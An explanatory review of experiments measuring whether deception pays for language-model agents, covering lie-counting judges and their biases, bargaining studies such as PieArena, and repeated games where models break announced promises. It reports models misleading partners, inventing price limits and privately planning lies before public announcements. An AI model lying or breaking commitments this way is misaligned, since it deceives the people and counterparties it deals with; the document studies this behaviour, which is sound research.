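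When a game has a fixed payoff table, researchers can calculate the effect of deception instead of estimating it from noisy results. Shi and colleagues do this for broken promises, but the answer depends on what they assume about the other players. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player pays to prevent it. Breaking a promise to volunteer is profitable if someone else volunteers, but leads to the large loss if nobody does.

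When researchers have only the records of finished games, they can use a regression with fixed effects to give each model and each opponent its own baseline. In effect, this compares a model's more deceptive games with its less deceptive ones, after allowing for the strength of the opponent. Zhu and colleagues use this method. It removes lasting differences in skill between models, but it can't remove the effect of whatever made a model lie more in some games than in others, such as a bad start or a stubborn opponent.

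Counting lies early in a game and payoffs at the end helps to establish which came first. In a year-long vending-machine simulation, researchers could compare each model's lies in the first month with its final balance. Losses after that month can't have caused those lies, though a bad first week could have. Every business that survives the month also has the same amount of time to lie. But the method doesn't separate the effect of lying from that of skill, and it misses models that save their lies for the end, when theory suggests that lying is most profitable.

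### When a language model counts the lies

When an LLM judge decides which messages are lies, its mistakes affect the estimate. Let *t* be the true share of messages that are lies. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of lies that it flags, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of honest messages that it correctly passes. The share of all messages that it flags is

*f* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*)

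Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity as an example. Theirs grades answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for lies. If 20% of messages are lies, the judge flags 42%. It overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any rate above it. If *s* and *c* are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

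*t* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This recovers the 20%. To estimate *s* and *c*, people have to label a sample of the messages that the judge has scored.

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to who won, they make lying appear to affect payoffs less than it does. Suppose the same judge labels whole games, half of the games contain lies, and lying raises a player's payoff by $10. Then 75% of the games it flags and 12.5% of the games it doesn't flag contain lies, so the difference in average payoff between the two groups is only about $6.

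The bias is harder to predict if the judge is better at detecting some models' lies than others'. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. One judge grading biology answers scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same correction for both models on these questions could produce a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate. A correction based on clumsy lies could fail in the same way on a model that lies more subtly.

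A judge that can see who won may find a link between lying and winning where none exists. Suppose 30% of winners and 30% of losers lie, and the judge catches 90% of the liars in both groups. If it is biased against winners, it might wrongly flag 40% of honest winners but only 20% of honest losers. It would then label 55% of winners and 41% of losers as liars. A bias in favor of winners would instead make lying look more common among losers.

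Experiments with other kinds of cue suggest that this is a realistic concern:

- *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges favored responses labeled as written in 2025 over responses labeled as written in 1950. On one dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16%.
- In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied correctly. It still failed the run after reading a false note from an earlier check, giving 0.70 where a judge without the note gave 0.99.
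- *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges that can see an earlier score. In the one case where the researchers tried to reduce its influence, neither a warning nor a request for step-by-step reasoning helped.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists, among other biases, a tendency to overlook errors in reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias might give too little attention to how a winner got its deal.

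Zhu and colleagues took unusual care with their lie judge. They gave it both sides' private instructions so it could check claims against the facts, but withheld which models were playing and how they ranked. However, they also gave it the final deal, which it could compare with the instructions to work out who did better.

Eight language models scored the same negotiations as candidates for the judge. They agreed only modestly on the number of lies (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their correlations with two people who had scored 96 transcripts ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, and GPT-5 was chosen because it had the highest correlation. The two people's lie counts had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other. Picking the best of eight models on a small sample probably makes GPT-5 look slightly more accurate than it is, and a correlation doesn't provide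 the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct its counts.

Some judges also showed bias towards or against models from their own family. Compared with the other judges, the GPT judges found 0.06 more lies per message in the transcripts of GPT models, and the Grok judge found 0.08 fewer in those of Grok models. Removing all scores that judges gave to their own family moved no model more than two places in the ranking by lie rate. But 0.06 is about a quarter of the 0.23 lies per message that the chosen judge recorded for GPT-5.

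Researchers can test for outcome bias by giving a judge the same transcript twice, with a different winner each time. To prevent the bias, they can cut the transcript before the final offer and remove any balances. They can also check that the judge is equally accurate on winners and losers by having people label a sample from each group. If they assign permission to lie at random, they can compare average payoffs with and without it even if the judge is inaccurate. They then need the judge's counts of lies only to estimate how much the permission changed the amount of lying.

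## Experiments in two-party bargaining

Negotiating programs bluffed before large language models existed. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to divide a set of items by exchanging messages in English. Some networks pretended to want items that were worthless to them, then gave those items up as if making a concession. In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games built by Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), language models told to act desperate earned about 20% more against GPT-4. Since the researchers chose which models would pretend, the gain came from their instruction, but either the pretence or another effect of the instruction, such as greater persistence, could explain it.

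Two larger studies from 2026 let the models choose whether to deceive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that models with an information advantage misled their partners but still got the worse deal. Zhu and colleagues found that the side that lied more tended to get slightly more.

### Informed players who mislead and earn less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran their six-round game with ten cheap goods, including rice, soap and bottled water. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself (mirror-play). Each model played 80 games in each of four conditions: both players knew the other's price limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. A player who didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. At least 97.5% of games in every condition ended in a trade, so differences in payoff come almost entirely from the price.

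Theory predicts that a player who knows both limits will take most of the surplus. The informed players took less than half of it in all ten cases:

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed seller's honesty (0–4) | Informed buyer's share | Informed buyer's honesty (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 1.04 | 35.1% | 1.01 |
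| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.20 | 36.9% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 1.13 | 33.4% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 1.25 | 34.5% | 1.23 |

Against the informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, the uninformed buyer took 70.1%. (The two shares add up to slightly less than 100% because a failed deal counts as zero for both.)

The honesty scores were all close to 1, the score for claims that mislead without being strictly false, and outright lies were rare. The uninformed players were mildly trusting, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them, but they still got the better price.

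One game over a six-pack of water shows how this can happen. The buyer, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, could pay up to $4.88 and knew that the seller would accept anything above $3.03. It opened at $3.50 and claimed that most stores sold the water for "well under $4", although its instructions gave its own market price as $4.88. The seller, who didn't know the buyer's limit, opened at $4.75 and came down to $4.40 and then $4.10. The buyer accepted, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus.

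### The pull of the opening price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. The uninformed player opens with an extreme price, and the informed player concedes towards it. They suggest that the informed player's claims aren't credible enough to move the price, whereas a bare opening offer makes no claim that the other side could doubt. (One sentence in their paper attributes the price gaps to concessions by the uninformed side, but the payoffs they report point the other way.)

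A simple rule shows that anchoring could produce this pattern without any lying. Suppose each player opens at the best price that the other might accept, as far as it knows, and the two then split the difference. In the rice game, sellers' limits range from $1.20 to $2.10 and buyers' from $2.10 to $3.00. Take a seller and a buyer in the middle of those ranges, with limits of $1.65 and $2.55:

| Who knows the other's limit | Seller opens at | Buyer opens at | Price | Seller's share under the rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers' actual share |
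|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.55 | $1.65 | $2.10 | 50% | 48% |
| Only the seller | $2.55 | $1.20 | $1.88 | 25% | 29% |
| Only the buyer | $3.00 | $1.65 | $2.33 | 75% | 68% |
| Neither | $3.00 | $1.20 | $2.10 | 50% | 47% |

An informed seller knows that this buyer will never pay $3.00, so it doesn't ask for that much. An uninformed seller asks for it and gets a higher price in the end. The rule gives the same percentages for all ten goods because the two ranges are equally wide for each good. The rule fits the Claude models and GPT-5.2 better than it fits GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, whose informed sellers took 41% and 42%.

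The sample dialogues also fit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print five from these experiments, and in each the final price is within 10 cents of the midpoint between the two opening offers. They picked most of these dialogues for extreme honesty or credulity scores, so the five aren't a representative sample. In one, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread wrote in its private notes that it would "open high near the top of the buyer's prior range to anchor". It asked for $3.20, more than the buyer's limit of $2.64. Later it told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, and it sold at that price, taking 74% of the surplus. The false limit may have helped hold the price there, but $2.30 is only 5 cents below the midpoint of the opening offers, so the seller might have done as well without claiming a limit.

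### Did the misleading claims cause the loss?

In these experiments, deceptive players didn't profit from their information advantage. This doesn't show that deception caused the poor result, because there was no group of honest informed players for comparison. Honest players might also have done poorly. If the seller in the rice game had disclosed that its minimum price was $1.65, the buyer might have offered $1.66 and refused to go higher.

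Lying is unlikely to be the reason informed sellers got smaller shares. Their shares were 15 to 19 percentage points lower than those of sellers in the condition where neither side knew the other's limit, yet the two groups were about equally dishonest, with honesty scores that differed by 0.11 or less for each model. The main difference between the two conditions was what the seller knew.

The uninformed side also misled its partners. In one rice game, a Qwen3.5-9B seller that didn't know the buyer's limit called an offer of $2.45 "a bit tight" for its quality standards, although it could have sold at $2.08. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty, and the seller took 71% of the surplus. If both sides mislead, the difference between their payoffs doesn't measure the effect of misleading.

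When neither side was informed, sellers scored lower on honesty than buyers for all five models. Sellers finished ahead of buyers with Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.5, about level with GPT-5.2, and slightly behind with the two Claude models. The less honest side therefore had no consistent advantage, though the two roles also had different instructions.

Comparing models doesn't show whether deception pays here, because each model played against itself. Nearly every game ended in a trade, so a model's average payoff was about half the surplus however much it lied. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest, with an average score of 1.11, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B all scored about 1.36, but their average payoffs were within one percentage point of one another. To find out whether Opus would beat a more honest model, researchers would have to let them play each other.

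### Final offers, challenged claims and bargaining without words

An information advantage can bring large gains under different rules. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller took turns instead of making offers at the same time. A negotiation lasted two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject, so the player who started also made the final offer.

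With two messages, the game is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When GPT-5.1 sellers went first and knew only that some profitable price existed, they took 68.8% of the surplus in completed deals. They took 97.3% when both sides knew each other's price limits. In six-message games with full information, sellers took 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second. GPT-5.1 used its last possible offer in more than half of these games, and about three quarters of those offers demanded a larger share than its previous offer. As in the theory, sellers could gain from the order of offers without making a false statement.

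Players can't make a final offer of this kind in the simultaneous-offer game, which may be why the informed players gained so little from their information. Erdogan and colleagues also report that when only one player received exact information, that player could still earn less than its partner if it moved second.

A false claim can fail when the other agent disputes it. In a related game, Erdogan and colleagues had two agents swap quantities of two goods that each valued differently. GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer that raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3% as "more balanced". Its partner objected, and they settled on a more even exchange. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed, perhaps by mistake rather than to deceive, that no exchange would benefit both sides. A Gemini model disputed this and obtained the exchange with the largest possible total gain. If the Gemini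 model had believed the claim, the negotiation could have ended without a trade, and both would have earned nothing.

Researchers can also study the value of talk by removing it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The main findings concern how much surplus the models create, which side captures it, and how the prompt changes the split. None of them shows what a buyer gains by misreporting demand.

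When the agents could send only numbers, the average share of GPT-5-mini buyers, who were the informed side, rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With the mid-sized and largest Gemini models, sellers gained instead. The restriction applied to both sides and removed honest messages along with false ones, so the comparison shows only that talk affects the split in ways that depend on the model.

The informed side's results also varied by developer. In mirror-play, informed buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. How patient the prompt told each agent to be had the largest influence and explained 90% of the differences in the split, so an instruction about patience can matter far more than anything an agent says about demand.

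### PieArena: thirteen models against one another

In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues let different models play one another (cross-play), so a dishonest model could meet a more honest one. They adapted the games from negotiation courses for business students. Each side's preferences and fallback option are private, and the two sides have up to six rounds to agree.

The cross-play uses three games. In Service Quote, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate seven issues, including salary, start date and location. In IP License, an inventor and a firm negotiate an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if a regulator approves the invention.

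In the games with several issues, both sides can gain by trading concessions. Suppose the inventor in IP License thinks approval is 80% likely and the firm thinks it is 20% likely. A bonus of $1 million is then worth $800,000 to the inventor on average, while the firm expects it to cost only $200,000. If the inventor gives up $500,000 of the upfront payment to get the bonus, each side expects to gain $300,000. A firm that exaggerates how much the bonus will cost it might get the inventor to give up $700,000 instead. Like the feigned interest of 2017, this kind of lie overstates how much the liar is conceding.

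Zhu and colleagues ran six negotiations per game for every pairing of models and roles. They then repeated all of them with extra prompts that made each model keep private notes on the other side's priorities and plan its next message.

### How the ranking model works

Because a win rate ignores the size of a win, Zhu and colleagues rank the models with a formula that predicts the share itself:

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = skill gap + role effect + speaking-order effect

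If *z* is zero, the expected share is 50%. In price haggling without the planning aid, GPT-5 had a skill score of 0.46 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had −0.55. Ignoring role and speaking order, this gap of 1.01 gives GPT-5 an expected share of 73%. The stronger role adds about 0.48 to *z* and the weaker role subtracts the same amount, so GPT-5's expected share is 82% in the stronger role and 63% in the weaker one. Speaking first slightly lowered a player's expected share in this game.

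Actual results vary around the expected share. The model describes this variation with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and estimates its width separately for each game. In an even match without the planning aid, the typical deviation from 50% is about 12 percentage points in price haggling and 27 in Hire Talent, so a single Hire Talent negotiation is weak evidence of skill.

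The formula is fitted to all the results at once, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the ranking, though it can with Elo. In predicting negotiations that weren't used to fit it, the formula had a squared error 14% lower than that of the best win-or-lose method tested.

A model's skill score reflects everything it does, lying included. It can't show how much of the skill comes from lies.

### Lie rates and results by model

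The table shows the results without the planning aid. A lie rate of 0.48 means 48 lies per 100 messages, and one message can contain several lies. The judge counted concrete false claims, such as an invented boss or a misstated budget, but not vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

| Model | Lies per message, several issues | Pie share, several issues | Lies per message, price only | Skill rank, price only |
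|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 56.1% | 0.24 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 49.8% | 0.35 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 46.2% | 0.38 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23 | 58.9% | 0.36 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 53.6% | 0.50 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 55.7% | 0.29 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.16 | 55.1% | 0.23 | 2 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.14 | 42.4% | 0.40 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 47.1% | 0.30 | 6 |
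| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 50.1% | 0.35 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 51.7% | 0.21 | 5 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.06 | 36.5% | 0.47 | 8 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.03 | 44.8% | 0.12 | 10 |

In the games with several issues, models that lied more tended to win a larger share of the value, with a correlation of about 0.47, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Most models lied more often in price haggling, where the three that lied most finished 12th, 8th and 13th. Zhu and colleagues suggest that lying is more common in haggling because the only persuasive arguments are about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

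A model can compete well without lying much. Across all three games, Grok 4 told about 11 lies per 100 messages, while Gemini 3 Pro told about 40. Yet Grok 4 took slightly more than half the pie in both kinds of game and ranked sixth of the 13 models overall, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. With the planning aid, it ranked third.

The planning aid also changed how often models lied, but had no consistent effect on their earnings. In price haggling, GPT-4.1 went from 0.38 lies per message to 0.62, and its share fell from 52.0% to 46.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.36 to 0.23, and its share rose from 44.7% to 48.7%. GPT-5 cut its lies by more than half, and its share fell by about 3 points. These results don't isolate the effect of lying on earnings, because the aid also changed the models' other tactics and their opponents had the same aid.

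### What one more lie goes with

To account for differences in skill, Zhu and colleagues compared negotiations between the same models, using a regression to predict one side's share of the pie from the difference between the two sides' lie rates. A side that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.23 percentage points more of the pie (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 5.2).

One more lie per message is a big difference, equal to six extra lies in a six-message negotiation. The gap in lie rates had a standard deviation of 0.575. A gap of that size went with 1.86 percentage points more of the pie, or 51.9% in an otherwise even match.

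The regression covers 3,270 negotiations from the two games with several issues, all of which ended in a verified agreement that left both sides better off than their fallback option. Zhu and colleagues ran 3,744 negotiations in these games, so the regression leaves out about 13%, including any that failed because of lying. It also leaves out price haggling, where lying was most common.

It also explains only how the two sides divided the total value, not how large that value was. In Hire Talent and IP License, a lie about priorities can hide a trade that would have helped both sides. If lying raises the liar's share from 50% to 51.9% but shrinks the total by more than about 3.6%, the liar ends up with less than it would have without lying.

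The same regression includes a reputation score, a second LLM judge's rating of each side's suitability as a long-term business partner. A better reputation than the opponent's was associated with a smaller share, by 22.8 percentage points for a gap spanning the full scale from 0 to 1. Actual gaps were small, with a standard deviation of 0.078, and a gap of that size was associated with a share 1.77 points smaller. Per standard deviation, the effects of lying and reputation are about equally large.

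This doesn't mean that a good reputation costs money, because generosity could both lower an agent's share and raise its reputation score. The reputation judge gave higher scores to agents that acknowledged the other side's constraints and offered concessions in return for concessions, and such agents may give more away. The judge also read only the conversation, without either side's private instructions, so it couldn't detect a false claim about a budget. The agents had no later dealings, so a good reputation couldn't bring in future business.

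### Why both studies can be right

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare a player who knows the other's limit with one who doesn't, while Zhu and colleagues compare negotiations between the same models in which one side lied more with those in which it lied less. Lying could therefore help a little in both studies even if an informed player still did much worse than an uninformed one.

The sizes of the two effects make this plausible. The informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller took 28.7% of the surplus. If misleading claims added 1.9 percentage points to its share, the figure from *PieArena*, an honest version would have taken 26.8%. The gain from misleading the buyer would then have been about a tenth of the 19-point gap between this seller and one that didn't know the buyer's limit.

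Differences between the games may also explain the results. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, the agents bargained over a single price, so a sensible buyer would ignore what a seller said about its costs. Zhu and colleagues' *PieArena* regression covers only negotiations with several issues, where a partner has more reason to listen because some information about priorities helps both sides. A liar can exploit that willingness to listen. The evidence for this explanation is thin. In *PieArena*, the same 13 models played both kinds of game and the same judge identified lies in both, but the regression leaves out price haggling, so it doesn't estimate what a lie earned there.

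Informed players in the first study all averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which leaves little variation to relate to payoffs. In *PieArena*, lie rates varied widely between models and between negotiations, and the thousands of deals are enough for a regression to detect an effect of 2 percentage points.

Anchoring may account for part of the *PieArena* result. A negotiator that opens with a harsher demand often needs a reason for it, and a model may invent one. The demand could then produce the extra share while the invented reason raises the lie count. The regression doesn't include opening offers, so it can't show whether a lie persuaded the other side or only accompanied a harsher demand.

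## Experiments with broken promises in one-shot and repeated games

In a game with a fixed payoff table, researchers can calculate the gain from a lie by subtracting one payoff from another, whereas in bargaining they had to estimate it from thousands of noisy deals. Shi and colleagues calculated this gain in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* for nine models and six one-round games. In a follow-up by largely the same team, models play ten rounds together, write their own announcements and see who kept their word.

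### Four classes of broken promise

The one-round study covers every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five. The software gives a model everyone's announcements, including one attributed to the model itself, and the model then makes its real choice. Combinations that differ only in who said what count once, which leaves 756 situations per model. Each model answered each situation five times, and the study used its most common answer.

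Shi and colleagues sort broken promises by two effects, both measured against keeping the promise:

| Class | Liar's payoff | Group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Same or better |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse |
| Altruistic | Same or lower | Better |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or worse |

The group's result has a different yardstick in each game. In the Weakest Link game, it is the lowest effort that any player makes. Players choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. Suppose two partners have both announced 3. The formula gives the following results for a model that had announced 5 and for one that had announced 1:

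| Actual effort | Payoff | After announcing 5 | After announcing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1, selfish | −1, sabotaging |
| 1 | 1 | +2, selfish | Promise kept |
| 2 | 2 | +3, selfish | +1, win-win |
| 3 | 3 | +4, win-win | +2, win-win |
| 4 | 1 | +2, win-win | 0, altruistic |
| 5 | −1 | Promise kept | −2, altruistic |

In both cases, the model gets its highest payoff by matching its partners' effort of 3. A model that announced an effort of 1 breaks its promise by doing this, but few people would object to the lie, since it raises each partner's payoff from −3 to 3.

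The paper states that only its fishing game offers all four classes, but its formulas contradict this. In that game, the lake collapses and everyone earns nothing if the total catch exceeds three fish per player. Nobody can profit by causing a collapse, so a selfish lie is impossible. The results still list some selfish lies, all in four-player groups, but too few to affect the overall findings.

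### How often models broke promises, and what they gained

Models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations, averaged over games and models. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size. Models told win-win lies 72.9% of the time when they were available, compared with 38.4% for selfish lies.

The lower figure partly reflects how the researchers count. In the Weakest Link example, a model that announces 5 and then plays 3 takes the most profitable option, but the researchers also count it as passing up a selfish lie. The Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game don't have this problem, because every profitable lie in them is selfish. In three-player groups, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B took every chance to lie profitably in both games. Qwen3-30B took none in the public goods game.

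Averaged over models, games and group sizes, the paper's results show that 29% of decisions were win-win lies, 16% selfish, 3% altruistic and 9% sabotaging. The last two kinds, about one broken promise in five, earned the liar nothing or lost it money. GPT-5 broke 64% of its promises and Llama-3.3-70B broke 59%, but only about 6% of GPT-5's broken promises brought it no gain, compared with about 40% of Llama's.

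Some of these losses look like mistakes. In the El Farol Bar game, each player goes out or stays home. A player who goes out gains 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise, while a player who stays home gets 0. In three-player groups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in every situation, which raised its payoff in half of them and lowered it in the other half.

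Other losses may be reasonable gambles, since the calculation assumes that everyone else keeps their word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, suppose only one model announced that it would volunteer. If it backs out, it gains 1 point if another player volunteers anyway and loses 5 if nobody does, so backing out has the higher expected payoff when the chance of another player volunteering is more than five in six.

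### What the subtraction measures

Each subtraction compares two payoffs that differ only because of the model's own action, so skill and luck can't distort the result. In this study's public goods game, the common pot grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, a player who withholds a token keeps 1 point but loses 0.5 points in returns from the pot. A model that promised five tokens and gave none therefore earns 2.5 points more than if it had kept its promise.

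A player that promises five tokens and withholds them gains 2.5 points, but it would gain the same amount by withholding five tokens it had never promised. The partners' actions are fixed in advance, so the announcement can't influence them. The result therefore captures the gain from breaking a promise after all announcements have been made, but not anything the liar gained by being believed. To measure that, researchers would need partners who respond to announcements. They could then compare a player who promises five tokens and gives none with one who openly promises none.

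A one-round game also gives partners no chance to retaliate by withholding their own tokens or warning others, so the study measures only the immediate gain from a lie.

### Ten rounds with a private plan

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents write private plans and then make public announcements in a fixed order, so later speakers see what earlier ones said. They then choose their actions privately. After each round, they see everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rate how much they trust each other agent from 1 to 5. The ratings and short notes go into the next round's planning prompt. The researchers ran each arrangement of models 20 times.

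When all five agents were the same model, how often they lied depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke a promise in the Weakest Link game but broke 62% of its promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from 10% in the fishing game to 99% in El Farol Bar. Where lying was most common, agents had already planned over 90% of their broken promises in private. The protocol may encourage this, because the planning prompt has agents state separately what they will do and what they will announce.

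The Diner's Dilemma shows why a lie rate alone doesn't predict earnings. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders cheap, each earns 3, and if everyone orders expensive, each earns 2. But switching to the expensive dish always raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8, because the dish is worth 5 more to that diner and adds only 1.2 to each diner's share of the bill.

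Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their promises and earned 2.00 each per round, while groups of Llama agents broke 98% and earned 2.99. The GPT agents promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and the Llama agents did the reverse. Claude broke all its promises in the first round and 6% in the second, but earned about 2.00 throughout because it kept ordering the expensive dish. Its lies gave it no advantage over its equally dishonest partners, and announcing its order truthfully did not reduce its earnings.

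In the Weakest Link game, the Claude players were completely honest and each earned 5.00, the highest possible payoff. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its promises and earned 0.62. As with mirror-play in bargaining, these groups can't show whether one liar gains an advantage over more honest players.

### Who won when different models met

To compare models directly, Shi and colleagues placed one agent among four copies of another model. The table shows results from the Diner's Dilemma when the lone agent spoke first. Lie rates are per round, and payoffs are averages over all ten rounds.

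| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's lie rate | Others' lie rate | Lone agent's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 47% | 79% | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 55% | 14% | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 68% | 88% | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 55% | 85% | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 66% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 21% | 10% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

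Llama lost to both GPT-5.2 and Claude. The paper attributes this to how the models treat announcements. Llama acts as if an announcement were a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding and order the expensive dish whatever anyone has said. Llama then pays part of the bill for meals its partners had promised not to order.

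This explanation fits Llama's losses to GPT-5.2 better than its losses to Claude. The payoffs imply that the four GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive dish, so their 79% lie rate means they usually promised to order the cheap one. The four Claude agents also always ordered the expensive dish, but they said they would 86% of the time. Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half its rounds with Claude, compared with about a third of its rounds with GPT-5.2. It lost more to the Claude agents even though they were usually honest, so false promises probably weren't the main source of that loss.

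Llama's own lies also reduced its earnings. Against the Claude agents, it announced the expensive dish in about 80% of rounds but ordered it in only about half. In roughly four in five of its broken promises, it therefore earned 3.8 points less than it would have by doing what it said. These are altruistic lies in the one-round study's terms, and they explain how Llama could lie about four times as often as its partners and earn almost nothing.

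It is unclear whether the winners needed to lie. When Claude spoke last among four Llama agents, its lie rate fell from 55% to 15%, but it still earned 5.54. When GPT-5.2 spoke last, its lie rate fell from 68% to 51%, and its payoff rose from 4.15 to 6.31. Speaking order changed along with the lie rate, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of a promise. Claude and GPT-5.2 gained their advantage over Llama mainly by ordering the expensive dish while Llama ordered the cheap one. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played each other, every agent ordered the expensive dish and earned the same payoff, although lie rates ranged from 10% to 66%.

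### The size of the gap and the speaking order

The gaps appeared in the first round, before any agent had a record to react to, and persisted through the tenth. Shi and colleagues' conference abstract gives a maximum gap of 5.00 points. In any single round of the Diner's Dilemma, a player who orders the expensive dish always scores 5 points more than one who orders the cheap dish, because they split the bill equally and the expensive dish is worth 5 points more. Averaged over all ten rounds, the largest gap in this game was 4.49 points, in favor of a GPT-5.2 agent speaking last among four Llama agents.

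According to the conference abstract, the gap "does not narrow" when the lone agent speaks last, even though it then hears everyone else's announcement first. In the full paper, the gap widened for a lone Llama agent, from 1.55 to 2.45 points behind the GPT agents and from 2.60 to 2.77 behind the Claude agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that hearing more announcements hurts an agent that trusts them. The abstract's claim isn't true of every pairing, though, because Claude's lead over four Llama agents narrowed from 4.04 to 3.56 when it spoke last.

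The study also tried groups with two agents of one model and three of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, two Llama agents reportedly finished 2.85 ahead of three GPT agents, which reverses the single-agent result. The single-agent results are more reliable, because some rows for the two-agent groups may be mislabelled. For example, two Llama agents are listed as earning 6.95 each in El Farol Bar among three Claude agents, although Llama earned about nothing in the other El Farol groups with Claude.

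### Gains that cost the partners little

The detailed El Farol results include some of the largest payoff gaps in the study, although the paper's text describes them as minimal. A lone Claude agent finished 7.36 points ahead of four Llama agents when it spoke first and 8.51 points ahead when it spoke last. The Llama agents broke 99% of their promises, and their near-zero payoffs suggest that they usually announced they would go out and then stayed home. Claude could profit by ignoring their announcements and having the bar to itself. The Llama agents earned about as little in all-Llama groups, so Claude didn't gain at their expense.

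In the fishing game, the agent that broke more promises caught more fish. Claude broke 77% of its promises and caught 3.58 fish a round, while the four Llama agents it played with broke 11% and caught 2.08 each. But when Llama agents played only among themselves, they caught just 2.05 each, which left their total well below the limit of 15. Claude was taking fish that the others left in the lake. It might have caught as many if it had announced the larger catch in advance, unless the Llama agents had responded by catching more.

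In the other three games, the single-agent gap was at most 0.62 points. An agent that keeps its promises loses most when the rules let others profit directly from its restraint, as they do when a group splits a bill.

### Why the exploited agents didn't retaliate

According to the repeated-game argument, an agent that breaks a promise should lose the others' future cooperation, and in the Diner's Dilemma that threat would have been enough to make breaking a promise unprofitable. A diner who orders the expensive dish while four others order the cheap one earns 6.8 points in that round. If the others then ordered the expensive dish for the remaining nine rounds, the diner would earn 2 points in each and finish with 24.8, compared with 30 if everyone had ordered the cheap dish throughout. The lone Claude agent earned about 60 because the four Llama agents kept ordering the cheap dish in over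 90% of rounds.

A lone Llama agent could have retaliated without lowering its own payoff, since a diner always gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, even if its partners never change their orders. Llama ordered the expensive dish in about half of its rounds with Claude and two thirds of those with GPT-5.2, which leaves the question of why it didn't do so every time.

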